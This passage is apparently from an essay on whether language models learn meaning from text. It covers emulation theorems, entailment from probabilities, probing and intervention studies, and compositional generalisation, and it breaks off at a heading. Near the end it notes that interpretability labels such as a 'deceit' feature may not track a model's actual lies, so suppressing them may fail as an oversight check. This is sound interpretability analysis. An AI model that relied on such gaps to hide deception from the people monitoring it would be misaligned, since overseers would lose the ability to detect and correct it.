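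Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It holds that whether a system has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so neither its training data nor its design can settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a system many of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. On their account, the octopus knows part of what there is to know about coconuts, just as someone who has never heard that water is H₂O knows part of what there is to know about water.

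*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this reply alongside two others. One is that words inherit their reference from the community, and the other is that only studying models' internal representations can settle the matter. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The disagreement is probably partly about the word "understand", so several researchers instead study abilities defined precisely enough to prove theorems about.

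### Semantic emulation

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argued that it could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't contain the outputs. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests, which assert that a piece of code gives a certain result. Bender and Koller granted that tests would help a learner built to recognise them.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such assertions could take a perfect learner. Their learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct yes or no, but it never gets the value itself. This is generous, since real text reveals such facts only through people's tendency to assert what is true. The learner *emulates* the language if it can do two things:

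- After finitely many questions, it stores a representation of any given expression.
- From two stored representations, and without asking anything more, it can tell whether the expressions share a value in any context where both can occur.

One method has to work for every language in a given class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which of them it faces.

Emulation is always possible if the languages are *strongly transparent*, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. The proof gives a recipe. Go through all the expressions, shortest first, and store for each one the position of the first expression with the same value. In the village language, the list of sentences begins like this:

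1. mip
2. tok
3. ba mip
4. ba tok

Since "ba ba ba tok" means the same as "ba tok", Vera stores both as 4. Every longer call means the same as one of these four, so four numbers are enough for infinitely many calls. Two calls have the same meaning exactly when they have the same number, so Vera would never be wrong about whether two calls mean the same thing, even though her numbers have nothing to do with weather.

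Emulation can fail when the value of an expression changes with its context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with short computer programs, but the same problem can arise in the village. Suppose each call begins with the number of the day, and the village adds "zun", which means the same as "mip" before day m and the same as "ba mip" from then on. The number m could be anything, and the change might never come. Vera asks about days 5, 80 and 1,000, and learns each time that "zun" agrees with "mip". She would store the same representation of "zun" whether the change comes on day 1,001 or never, so in one of those cases she will eventually be wrong. Asking about more days would not help, because the change could still come after the last day she asks about.

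This problem resembles Kripke's puzzle about *quus*, and it arises for experience as well as text. A villager who watched the weather on the same three days would know no more than Vera about day 1,001. Neither knows the number m, which either could learn from a sentence. Merrill and colleagues also note that limiting the size of the contexts makes the task easy. If there were only a million days, Vera could find m in about twenty questions by halving the range each time. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that text is a worse source than experience, and Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages.

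The paper describes another difficulty that seems more relevant to text from the internet. Suppose many authors contribute to the log, and it records two sentences as equivalent whenever at least one author would treat them as equivalent. Even infinitely many questions might then fail to settle which sentences really are equivalent. Real text poses less of a problem because it also shows how often authors treat two sentences as equivalent.

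### Training models on equations

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested emulation with real networks. They built logical formulas from T, F, "and", "or" and "not", and trained small models from scratch on 819 million lines of the form a=b, where a and b were formulas with the same truth value. No line had a bare T or F on either side. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, to judge whether two unfamiliar formulas had the same truth value.

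The probe was right 98.8% of the time with a model built like GPT-2, compared with 50% for an untrained network. Without lines of the form a=a in the training data, the probe did no better than chance. Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that "not T" also reversed the meaning of T in certain other parts of the formula. This broke strong transparency, and the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. A model that learned by filling in blanks did worse on the original formulas and no better than chance on the altered ones.

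For English, Wu and colleagues used descriptions that can replace names in some contexts but not others. Anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos, but someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same person. Wu and colleagues proved that a language with contexts of the second kind cannot be strongly transparent, assuming that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts. They joined a clause of each kind in one sentence, replaced a name with a description in one clause, and trained a probe to judge whether the meaning had changed. The probe was right 50.4% of the time on GPT-2-XL and 51% on BERT-large, about as good as guessing. Both models date from around 2019, so the result shows little about current systems.

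The near-perfect score on the formulas also shows that emulation does not require knowing which interpretation was intended. If T stood for falsehood and F for truth, and "and" and "or" traded meanings, every formula would have the opposite value. Formulas that had the same value before would still match, so all 819 million lines would remain correct, and the models could not have learned the intended interpretation from them.

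### Reading entailment off probabilities

Few pairs of sentences mean exactly the same thing, so it would be more useful to recover entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every world where x is true. "Ba mip" entails "tok", because if nothing is falling on the pass, only clear frost is left. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argued in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one can recover this relation from the probabilities of texts if the model's probabilities are exactly right and its training text came from cooperative speakers.

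They begin with very simple speakers. Each believes herself to be in some world w, picks a sentence at random from those true in w, and then picks another in the same way, with stopping always an option. Let n(w) be the number of options in w. The chance that she says x and then y is 1/n(w)² if both are true in w, and zero otherwise. A text doesn't reveal which world its speaker had in mind, so an ideal model learns the average over all worlds, weighted by the probability p(w) that a speaker is in each:

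p(xy) = Σ p(w)/n(w)², over the worlds where x and y are both true

p(xx) = Σ p(w)/n(w)², over the worlds where x is true

The sum for p(xx) contains everything in the sum for p(xy), plus a positive amount for each world where x is true and y is false. So the two sums are equal exactly when there is no such world, that is, when x entails y.

Suppose the lookouts choose among "mip", "tok", "ba mip" and "ba tok". Two of these are true in any weather, so n(w) is always 3. If rain has a chance of 50%, snow 40% and clear frost 10%, Vera will find these proportions in her log:

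| x | y | p(xy) | p(xx) | x entails y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba mip" | "tok" | 0.1/9 = 1.1% | 0.1/9 = 1.1% | yes |
| "tok" | "ba mip" | 0.1/9 = 1.1% | 0.5/9 = 5.6% | no |
| "mip" | "tok" | 0.4/9 = 4.4% | 0.9/9 = 10% | no |
| "ba tok" | "mip" | 0.5/9 = 5.6% | 0.5/9 = 5.6% | yes |

She can fill in the last column by comparing the two before it, without knowing what any call is about.

People don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who follow Grice's principles and weigh what a sentence would tell the hearer against the effort of saying it. Having said x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

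exp(α·I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the information that y adds for the hearer, c is the cost of saying it, and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. Ending the text, written $, adds no information. If x entails y, then y adds none either, so the chance of y relative to stopping depends only on the costs. The same is true of a speaker who has just said y and considers repeating it. So if x entails y,

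p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

After x, in other words, y is exactly as superfluous as it would be after y itself.

The 2022 paper claimed that the equation holds only when x entails y. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, report an erratum to this claim, because the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x. Few speakers who say x also believe y, but those who do are very likely to say y because it is important news. If one speaker in a hundred believes y, and that speaker is a hundred times as likely to say y as someone for whom it would be redundant, the average probability of saying y after x is the same as it would be if x entailed y.

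Vera would also need an enormous log. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated in 2022 that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting texts would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, a large model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but they doubted that real models would do this well enough. The test depends on p(yy), the probability that a sentence y occurs twice in a row, and people hardly ever repeat a sentence that way. In a simulated language with three worlds and seven utterances, however, a simple statistical model did separate entailing pairs from the rest.

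### A test that worked backwards

The 2024 paper tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with pairs of English sentences that people had already labelled. For each pair it computed

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

which should be close to zero if x entails y and higher if it doesn't. The scores distinguished the two kinds of pair well above chance, though far from perfectly, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better here too. But they did so in the wrong direction. Entailing pairs tended to have the *higher* scores, so the models found y more likely after x when x already implied it. Sentences that tested "and" and "or" were an exception and followed the original theory.

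Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than the theory allows. They found that 0.24% of the sentences sampled from Wikipedia, and 1.88% of those from one news collection, followed from the five sentences before them. On a cautious estimate, ideally cooperative speakers would produce at most a few such sentences in every 100,000. Some writers repeat themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complains about a lemon in his beer and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others sum up or draw a conclusion.

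Merrill and colleagues adjusted the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case the hearer missed something, but it still worked backwards, so such repetition would not explain the reversal. They think a more promising explanation is that x can make y easier to take in, as an argument does for its conclusion. That might make y more likely after x, but it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. They also allow that the models may misjudge the probabilities. Another possibility is that a sentence entailed by another usually shares its topic, and models expect a text to stay on topic. Some of the effect would then have little to do with entailment.

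The experiment supports the idea that probabilities of texts carry information about how meanings are related, but it counts against the theory of how a learner could extract that information. Merrill and colleagues learned which way to read the scores by checking them against labelled pairs. Vera has no labels, and if she relied on the theory of cooperative speakers, she would often mistake entailment for non-entailment.

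### Relations without the assignment

Even if Vera overcame all these difficulties and knew the exact probability of every possible log, she couldn't tell L from L'. The two languages differ only in that rain and clear frost are swapped, so they contain the same entailments. In a village that uses L', where the chance of rain is 10%, snow 40% and clear frost 50%, lookouts who choose at random among true calls would produce the same figures as in the table above. Vera's log could have come from a rainy village that speaks L or a frosty one that speaks L', so she can't use it to work out whether to pack a cape or ice spikes when she hears "mip".

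Even so, she has learned a great deal from the log. Of the 64 ways to give meanings to "mip" and "tok", only six fit the entailments if "ba" is denial, because only "mip" must be true in one world, only "tok" in another, and both in the third. Without the log she would need six facts to single out L, but with it three are enough: that "mip" is true in the rain, that "tok" is false in the rain, and that "mip" is true in the snow.

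This seems the best way to understand what is right in Piantadosi and Hill's reply. They cite one study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of human colour space, and another in which models needed only a few examples to align their internal structure with the real one. English is far richer than the village language, and there may be few ways to swap its meanings without changing some of the relations or frequencies. But a learner can use this only if it has something to match the pattern against. If Vera knew from another source that rain is more common on the pass than clear frost, the frequencies in her log would favour L. A system that has only the text has no other source. It could perhaps translate the calls into another language with the same pattern, but Bender and Koller accept that accurate translation may not require understanding, and Lewis's complaint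 about Markerese would also apply to such a translation.

Emulation therefore gives Vera only part of recognitional grasp. She can tell that a lookout who calls "mip" and then "ba mip" about the same weather has said something false, but she can't tell that a single "mip" is false under a clear sky. She doesn't need explicit grasp to do this, since she can store and compare her numbers without a concept of L.

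The theorems don't establish tacit grasp either, because Vera could give the same answers with or without an inner state that corresponds to "ba", much as Evans's two speakers agreed about all hundred sentences. Even if her inner states mirrored a grammar for L, they would mirror the matching grammar for L' equally well. Her "mip" would have to get its meaning, that something is falling, from elsewhere, perhaps from the borrowed reference that Mandelkern and Linzen describe.

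## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can look inside a language model, whereas nobody can look inside Vera to see whether she has a state for "ba". They can record every number in the network while it processes a sentence, change some of the numbers, and run it again. Working out what the numbers mean is difficult. At each layer, the network turns each word into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activity, and no single number has to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

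Researchers who report that a model "represents meaning" may have found any of several things. Suppose a network trained on the village's calls has just read "ba tok", which is true only in mild rain. Its activity might contain:

- a state of the described situation, which goes with mild rain whatever words led to it
- a word-by-word assignment, in which one state for "tok" makes the same contribution to every call containing the word
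- a rule of combination, a single mechanism by which "ba" denies whatever sentence follows it

Only the assignment and the rule bear directly on tacit grasp of L. A villager who had memorized a list of calls would also think of rain on hearing "ba tok", so having that thought doesn't show how he arrived at it.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of this research uses probes, as the experiments on logical formulas did. A probe could succeed even if the network merely copied its input, by working out the weather from the copied words. For example, if a call has two places before "tok", each either empty or holding a "ba", it is freezing exactly when both places hold a "ba" or both are empty. A probe with a layer or two of its own could learn this rule.

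A *linear* probe could not do this. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs "freezing" if the total exceeds a threshold t. Classifying plain "tok" correctly requires 0 > t. Classifying a single "ba" correctly in either place requires w₁ ≤ t and w₂ ≤ t. But then w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t, which is below t because t is negative, so the probe misclassifies "ba ba tok". If a linear probe does recover the weather from a real network, the network must have done some of the computation.

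Even so, the network may not use the information that the probe reads. Suppose a lookout's hair curls in damp air. A villager could tell the weather from her hair even if she never consults it when deciding what to call. To find out whether she does, he would have to straighten it and see if her calls changed. Researchers can test a network in the same way, by changing its internal state and seeing whether its output changes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) cites an experiment in which erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the matching verb, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information.

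### Harding's conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these points into three conditions. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the activity could in principle get the property wrong (Misrepresentation). She intended them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

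For Information she uses a standard measure:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before observing the activity h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If there is frost on half of all mornings, H(Z) is one bit, so if a probe's expected error is 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about frost.

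It is much harder to establish that a model uses information. Harding's test is to remove the information, leave the activity otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model performs worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract information from the activity, so she proposes removing the information until no plausible probe can detect it. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary. The same activity also carries other information, which the removal might damage. For example, BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, should choose "waves" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Erasing whether each noun is singular or plural might also damage the model's record of which noun is the subject, which would make its mistakes difficult to interpret.

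An intervention can also fail to remove all the information it targets, so the network may still be using that information even if the intervention has no effect. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) discusses earlier work in which researchers removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers and found that later layers could recover it, probably because BERT also encoded it in ways that a linear method missed. (This is Adam Davies, not the Martin Davies who proposed the constraints on tacit knowledge.)

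Misrepresentation matters because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Millière and Buckner describe how to test such an explanation. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe decodes "plural" from the model's activity. The experimenter changes the activity until the probe decodes "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the error. This seems to me the most persuasive kind of intervention, because few changes would correct a particular mistake, whereas damage almost anywhere can make a network worse.

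*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition on information but drops Misrepresentation as a test of whether something is a representation. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. This second point seems more important for tacit grasp. "Tok" has the same meaning in L whether a villager is packing, catching a liar or drawing a conclusion, so a state that the network used in only one exercise would fall far short of being a state for the word.

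### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding gives the most direct argument that language models can have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Davies denied that neural networks have such knowledge because of his requirement of syntactic structure, which says that inputs sharing an element of meaning must also share some physical feature. A network's activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee may have no common feature for a single mechanism to respond to.

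Budding replaces Davies's shared feature with similarity. A language model represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. She argues that this lets the network identify related inputs and process them in similar ways, which is the role Davies gave the shared feature.

Closeness alone does not seem enough, because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts. A network that learned from contexts might well put them near each other, yet a competent speaker must not treat them alike. For single words, there may be a simpler answer to Davies. A model starts with the same numbers for a token whatever the context, so all sentences containing that token share something physical at the start. Causal systematicity depends on whether one mechanism then handles all those sentences.

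For that constraint, Budding relies on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early large language model. They first looked for the place where the network stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted its activity until it stopped predicting "Paris", and then restored the original values piece by piece until the right answer returned. This pointed to certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They then changed the weights there so that the network would associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. (In another of Budding's examples, a model whose Eiffel Tower has moved to Berlin reports that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.)

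In Davies's test of revision, this pattern points to a single state and not a list. Budding considers the evidence preliminary, because some edits failed to spread and others spread too far. One reason may be that the same parts of a network often contribute to several unrelated tasks. A 2023 replication by Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits at other locations worked about as well. The tracing method may therefore not show where the common cause is, and a fact may be spread over several layers.

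A more serious problem is that the experiment concerns facts, not meanings. If someone persuaded a fluent speaker that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, she would give wrong directions to it, but her English would be as good as before. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has the same truth condition in L whatever she believes. Changing the meaning of "tower" would also affect sentences about the Tower of London, and Meng and colleagues would have counted that as a failed edit. Their result is not evidence for a word-by-word assignment or a rule of combination. It does suggest that one state in a trained network can underlie many related answers, which makes Davies's general doubt about networks less convincing.

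### Beakers, chests and keys

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked inside BART and T5, two models that read a passage and then write a continuation, for representations of the state of the situation described. They used two collections of texts. Texts in Alchemy list the contents of several beakers and then give human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Texts in TextWorld follow a player exploring rooms in a text game. If the only thing in a chest is a key, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, although the sentence doesn't mention the chest.

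They looked for something close to Lewis's sets of worlds. In the theory they used, a text leaves open a set of possible situations, and each new sentence changes the set. In the village example, "mip" leaves w1 and w2 open, and adding "tok" leaves only w2, where it is snowing. A statement counts as true if it holds in every situation still open, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise.

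Li and colleagues trained both models further on such texts, froze them, and trained linear probes to judge statements about each object. The table gives the share of objects, and of whole situations, for which every judgement was right.

| What the judgements came from | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
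| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the commonest outcome | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The Alchemy result for single beakers is less impressive than it looks, because guessing that nothing had changed would get 62.7% of them right. The results for whole situations contrast more clearly with this baseline. Most of the models' ability came from their earlier training on general text. When a network had been trained only on Alchemy texts, the probe got 62.8% of the beakers right, about the same as the baseline.

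Li and colleagues also altered the models' activity directly. They wrote two passages that began with the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the model's activity for the first passage, they replaced the part for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second passage. No text had produced this mixture, but a model that treated it as a description would have to treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the unmixed activity. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

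This is good evidence that the models use a state of the described situation, at least for beakers, but it does not show how they construct that state from words. Even the odd villager who finds the last word of a call and counts the "ba"s would have a state for rain, and replacing it would change what he packed. Li and colleagues also did not test Misrepresentation, because they left open whether the models' mistakes came from mistaken states.

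Later work complicates the result. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) compared probing results for simple procedural texts with the models' predictions. The two disagreed, which suggests that the models either did not represent the entities' states or did not use them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, on texts about moving objects between seven boxes. Probes of the activity at the final token found no consistent record of where everything was. Probe scores on such a task would tend to exaggerate what the model has recorded, because any given object is absent from at least six of the seven boxes and a probe could score well just by answering "not present".

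The 2026 finding need not contradict the earlier one. Li and colleagues found the state of a beaker mainly in the activity for that beaker's description, not in one place for the whole scene. A model that keeps no complete table could still answer a question about a box by going back to the moves that involve it. Similarly, a villager could remember the calls and work out the weather only when he needs to pack.

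Such a model would still have to keep track of which object goes with which box. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt that found a mechanism for this in language models. The network marks a thing and its attribute as a pair by adding the same sort of pattern to the activity for both. Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt have since proposed using "propositional probes" to monitor how a model represents the state of the world that a text describes. Researchers can use these probes to read the result of the model's interpretation, and can learn a little from the markers about how the network produces it.

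### A robot on a grid

If the model's activity contained only a record of the words, a powerful probe could learn to interpret that record itself. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on programs for Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Karel's five instructions are to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training texts showed five starting grids, the five grids that resulted from running a program, and then the program itself, which had six to ten instructions.

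The training texts never showed the intermediate grids. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. As it wrote, Jin and Rinard probed its activity for where the robot would be after each instruction, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe's combined score for the three was 63.2%, and probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%.

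Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. Five instructions allow about 12.2 million programs of six to ten steps, and the training texts contained at most 4% of them. The tests also included programs shorter than any in training.

The probes with extra layers did much better than the linear one, so they might have been computing what the robot would do rather than reading it from the model's activity. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to predict what the robot would do under those meanings. If the model had merely recorded which instructions it wrote, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. They were less accurate, which suggests that the model's activity was already organised around the original meanings.

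They also asked whether the model's activity predicted instructions it had not yet written. Two steps ahead, their best probe scored 77.3%, while guessing that the robot's current state would stay the same would score 75.6%. One step ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and the guess scored 83.9%. This is slight evidence of planning, although the guess has the advantage of perfect knowledge of the current state.

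The probes again read a state of the described situation, but the control also gives evidence about individual instructions. If changing what the instructions mean makes the network's activity harder to interpret, the network probably treats them as having particular effects. This indirectly supports a word-by-word assignment, but it does not show one state per instruction. The control also did not test Use, because it changed what the probes had to learn and left the network's activity the same.

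This experiment is also compatible with Bender and Koller's doubts about learning meaning from form, because the grids before and after each program serve the same purpose as the programmers' tests that Bender and Koller had allowed for. Vera's log would be similar if it recorded what people packed before and after each call.

Even with the grids, the text has another interpretation. Jin and Rinard turned each grid into a sequence of tokens by listing its squares in order. Someone could read each row of the grid from right to left and swap the meanings of the tokens for an east-facing and a west-facing robot. "Turn right" would then mean turn left, and all 500,000 texts would still be correct. Nothing in the network would show which interpretation was intended, just as nothing in Vera's log distinguishes L from L'.

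Something outside the network would have to settle what its internal states are about, perhaps their function. Philosophers have long discussed a frog whose brain state responds to flies but sometimes also to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. If its meaning depends on its function, and that function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it. Millière and Buckner note that predicting text seems to give a model's states a function only within language. They cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on people's preferences can give some of those states functions that involve the world. On that view, two models with equally good internal maps could differ in what the maps are about because their developers trained them for different purposes.

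### Swapping parts of an inference

An interchange intervention looks for a rule of combination more directly, by changing the network's activity between steps. It starts with a hypothesis about those steps, for example that the network interprets "ba ba tok" by first interpreting "ba tok" and then negating the result. The experimenter finds a place that might hold the intermediate result, records the activity there while the network processes "mip" alone, and inserts that activity in the same place while the network processes "ba ba tok". If the hypothesis is right, the network should now negate "something is falling" and so give the output for clear frost. A network that counted the "ba"s would have no intermediate result to replace.

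Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts applied the method to BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a word. "She owns a poodle" entails "She owns a dog", but under negation the direction reverses, so "She doesn't own a dog" entails "She doesn't own a poodle". The researchers compared BERT with a simple algorithm that stores how the two words are related and then takes any negation into account. They copied BERT's internal activity from one example to another. They then checked whether BERT's answer changed in the cases where swapping the stored relation would change the algorithm's answer.

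They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, in which BERT behaved like the algorithm. They had picked the most promising of 36 places in the network. A full search for groups would have taken too much computing, so they used a quick method that may have missed larger ones. Within each group, then, BERT had something like a single state for the relation between two words and used it as the algorithm would, but they could not show this for the whole collection.

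*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extended the method to test whether a network follows a whole tree of steps. A typical problem pairs "every baker happily eats some stale bread" with "some angry baker does not eat some bread", which contradict each other. The hypothesis was that the network first compares small phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and then combines the results until it reaches the relation between the full sentences. For each step, the researchers looked for a location in the network that performed the same function. To check that a location affected the output, they focused on pairs of examples where transferring its activity from one to the other changed the answer.

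The match in such problems seems to have been incomplete. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a BERT model that answered about 90% of them correctly. Interchange interventions showed that it only partially represented how matching phrases were related. The paper's remedy was to train the network to follow the steps. This training would have been unnecessary if the network had already been using the general procedure, so its correct answers probably came partly from other methods that happened to work on most of the sentences.

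These experiments come closer to showing tacit grasp than any beaker probe does. They are evidence that models use intermediate steps of the kind a compositional grammar describes, though only for small families of sentences. They also concern only entailments, which are the same in L and L'.

Adam Davies and his colleagues proposed a related test of word knowledge in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They count a model as competent if its answers depend on the features that matter to the task and not on others that happen to go with them. For example, a model that completes "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" with a word like "device" should rely on the relation between a thing and its kind. The researchers selected 14 relations, such as being a kind of something, being part of something and being capable of something, and altered BERT's and RoBERTa's activity for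 each in turn. If a model is competent, altering the relevant relation should change its answer, while altering any of the other 13 should make little difference. This guards against crediting a model that relies only on which words tend to go together. But even a perfect result would not separate knowledge of meaning from knowledge of fact, because knowing that lasers are devices is partly knowledge about lasers.

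### New combinations of familiar words

A model with a general rule for combining words should be able to handle sentences unlike any in its training. Researchers can't easily check this with a commercial model, since its training text may have contained similar sentences. They therefore make up small languages, leave certain combinations out of the training examples and test a network on the omitted combinations.

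The results depend on which kinds of sentences are left out of training. Millière and Buckner report that standard networks of the kind used for language models are nearly perfect at putting a familiar word in a familiar position where it didn't appear in training. This is similar to what the learner in Evans's language does in working out the other ninety sentences from ten. But in tests by Yao and Koller in 2022, such networks almost always failed when the structure of the sentence was new. For example, networks trained on sentences where phrases like "on the table" modify an object could not use these phrases to modify a subject. They also failed when sentences had more of these phrases nested inside one another than the training sentences did.

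A network that handles new words but not new structures seems to assign meanings to words without having a general rule for combining them. It might have a separate rule for each familiar pattern, much as the speaker with the 20-axiom theory has to revise each predicate separately. A 2024 study led by Zhengxuan Wu argued that this conclusion underestimates the networks. The tests required answers in a logical notation that contained accidental regularities, such as a link between a kind of phrase and its position in the answer. When the researchers rewrote the training examples to remove these regularities while preserving the examples' meanings, the networks did much better on new structures. This is a reasonable defence of what networks can learn, but it also shows that they will learn an accidental pattern when their training data contains one.

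In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to work out each new one from a few examples. It did as well as people on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. Critics later found that it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, that its performance depended on which labels went with which meanings, and that it could not handle more repetitions than it had seen in training. The dependence on labels is the most damaging to a claim of tacit grasp, because a rule should still work when a word is replaced. If a village changed its word for frost from "tok" to "gub", a speaker with a rule for "ba" should be able to apply it as before after learning the new word.

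Other researchers have examined the internal workings of small networks to see how they combine items. In 2025 Tang and colleagues worked out the algorithm one network used to solve new combinations in an artificial task. Different parts of the network did different jobs, such as passing along an item's position or fetching the item that a function should apply to. In another 2025 study, a network that had to keep track of variables learned to use its activity as a kind of addressable memory, storing a value in one place and retrieving it later. Both networks learned rules of combination, because in each the same mechanism handled many different contents. But they were trained on purpose-built tasks, and a model trained on ordinary text may not have learned a comparable procedure for English.

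Millière and Buckner conclude that such networks can learn systematic procedures without the fixed symbols of a traditional computer program. Whether this is enough for competence depends partly on whether we compare the networks with an ideal system that never fails or with people, who also lose track of long sentences. An ideal system is probably too demanding a standard for tacit grasp, because Martin Davies required a common cause behind a pattern of use, and a common cause can be unreliable, as Ada's switch was.

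A network might instead rely on a collection of shortcuts, such as ten mechanisms for "ba" that each work for only some calls. If the calls were well chosen, it might give as many right answers as Ada. But damage to one mechanism would affect only some of the network's calls with "ba", while an injury to Ada's switch would affect all of hers. The four groups of examples in BERT could reflect such a collection, or a single mechanism that the search failed to trace across all the examples. Changing the activity at one place and counting how many sentences the model then handles differently would help distinguish these possibilities, and the result could also fall between a complete rule and a mere list.

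## What competence without grasp means for interpreting and testing models

Suppose a model is close to the list end of that range. It uses English well, even in sentences nobody has written before, but its answers come from many overlapping shortcuts, and none of its internal states functions as a word's entry in a grammar for L. It might be indistinguishable in conversation from a better organised model, but the difference would matter to people trying to interpret its internal states or predict its later behaviour from a test.

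### Components and their labels

A researcher who looks for the place where a network stores the meaning of "ba" assumes that there is one. Ada has such a place, a switch, but a network with ten shortcuts for "ba", each good for some calls, does not. In that network, the researcher would probably find the most frequently used shortcut and then expect it to account for calls that the other nine handle.

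Something like this seems to have happened with Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on move transcripts from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that linear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When experimenters altered the activity for one square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggests that what looks like a single internal board is the product of a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but usually combine to give the right result. If so, "the board" is a fair name for what the rules jointly produce, but that description isn't enough to predict in which positions the rules will fail.

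Labels for smaller parts of a network raise a similar problem. Researchers often divide a network's activity into features, patterns that occur with some inputs and not others, and label each feature by looking at the inputs that produce it most strongly. Suppose a feature is active after "tok" and "ba ba tok" but not after "ba tok" or "ba ba ba tok". "Freezing" would be a natural label, but "an even number of 'ba's before 'tok'" fits just as well and has nothing to do with weather. The call "ba mip" can separate the two, because it is true only in clear frost and doesn't contain "tok". If the feature is active after "ba mip", "freezing" still fits, but so does "time to pack ice spikes". More tests would rule out more labels but never leave just one, much as a test of any fixed length can't rule out every function that differs only beyond that length.

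Even a label that passes every test only summarises, in the researcher's English, when a feature occurs. It doesn't show that the network uses a feature labelled "freezing" as a sign of freezing, though people who use labels to change a model's behaviour assume that it does. If a feature labelled "deceit" actually responds to stories about deceitful people, suppressing it might make the model's fiction worse without affecting its lies.

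### Probes for truth

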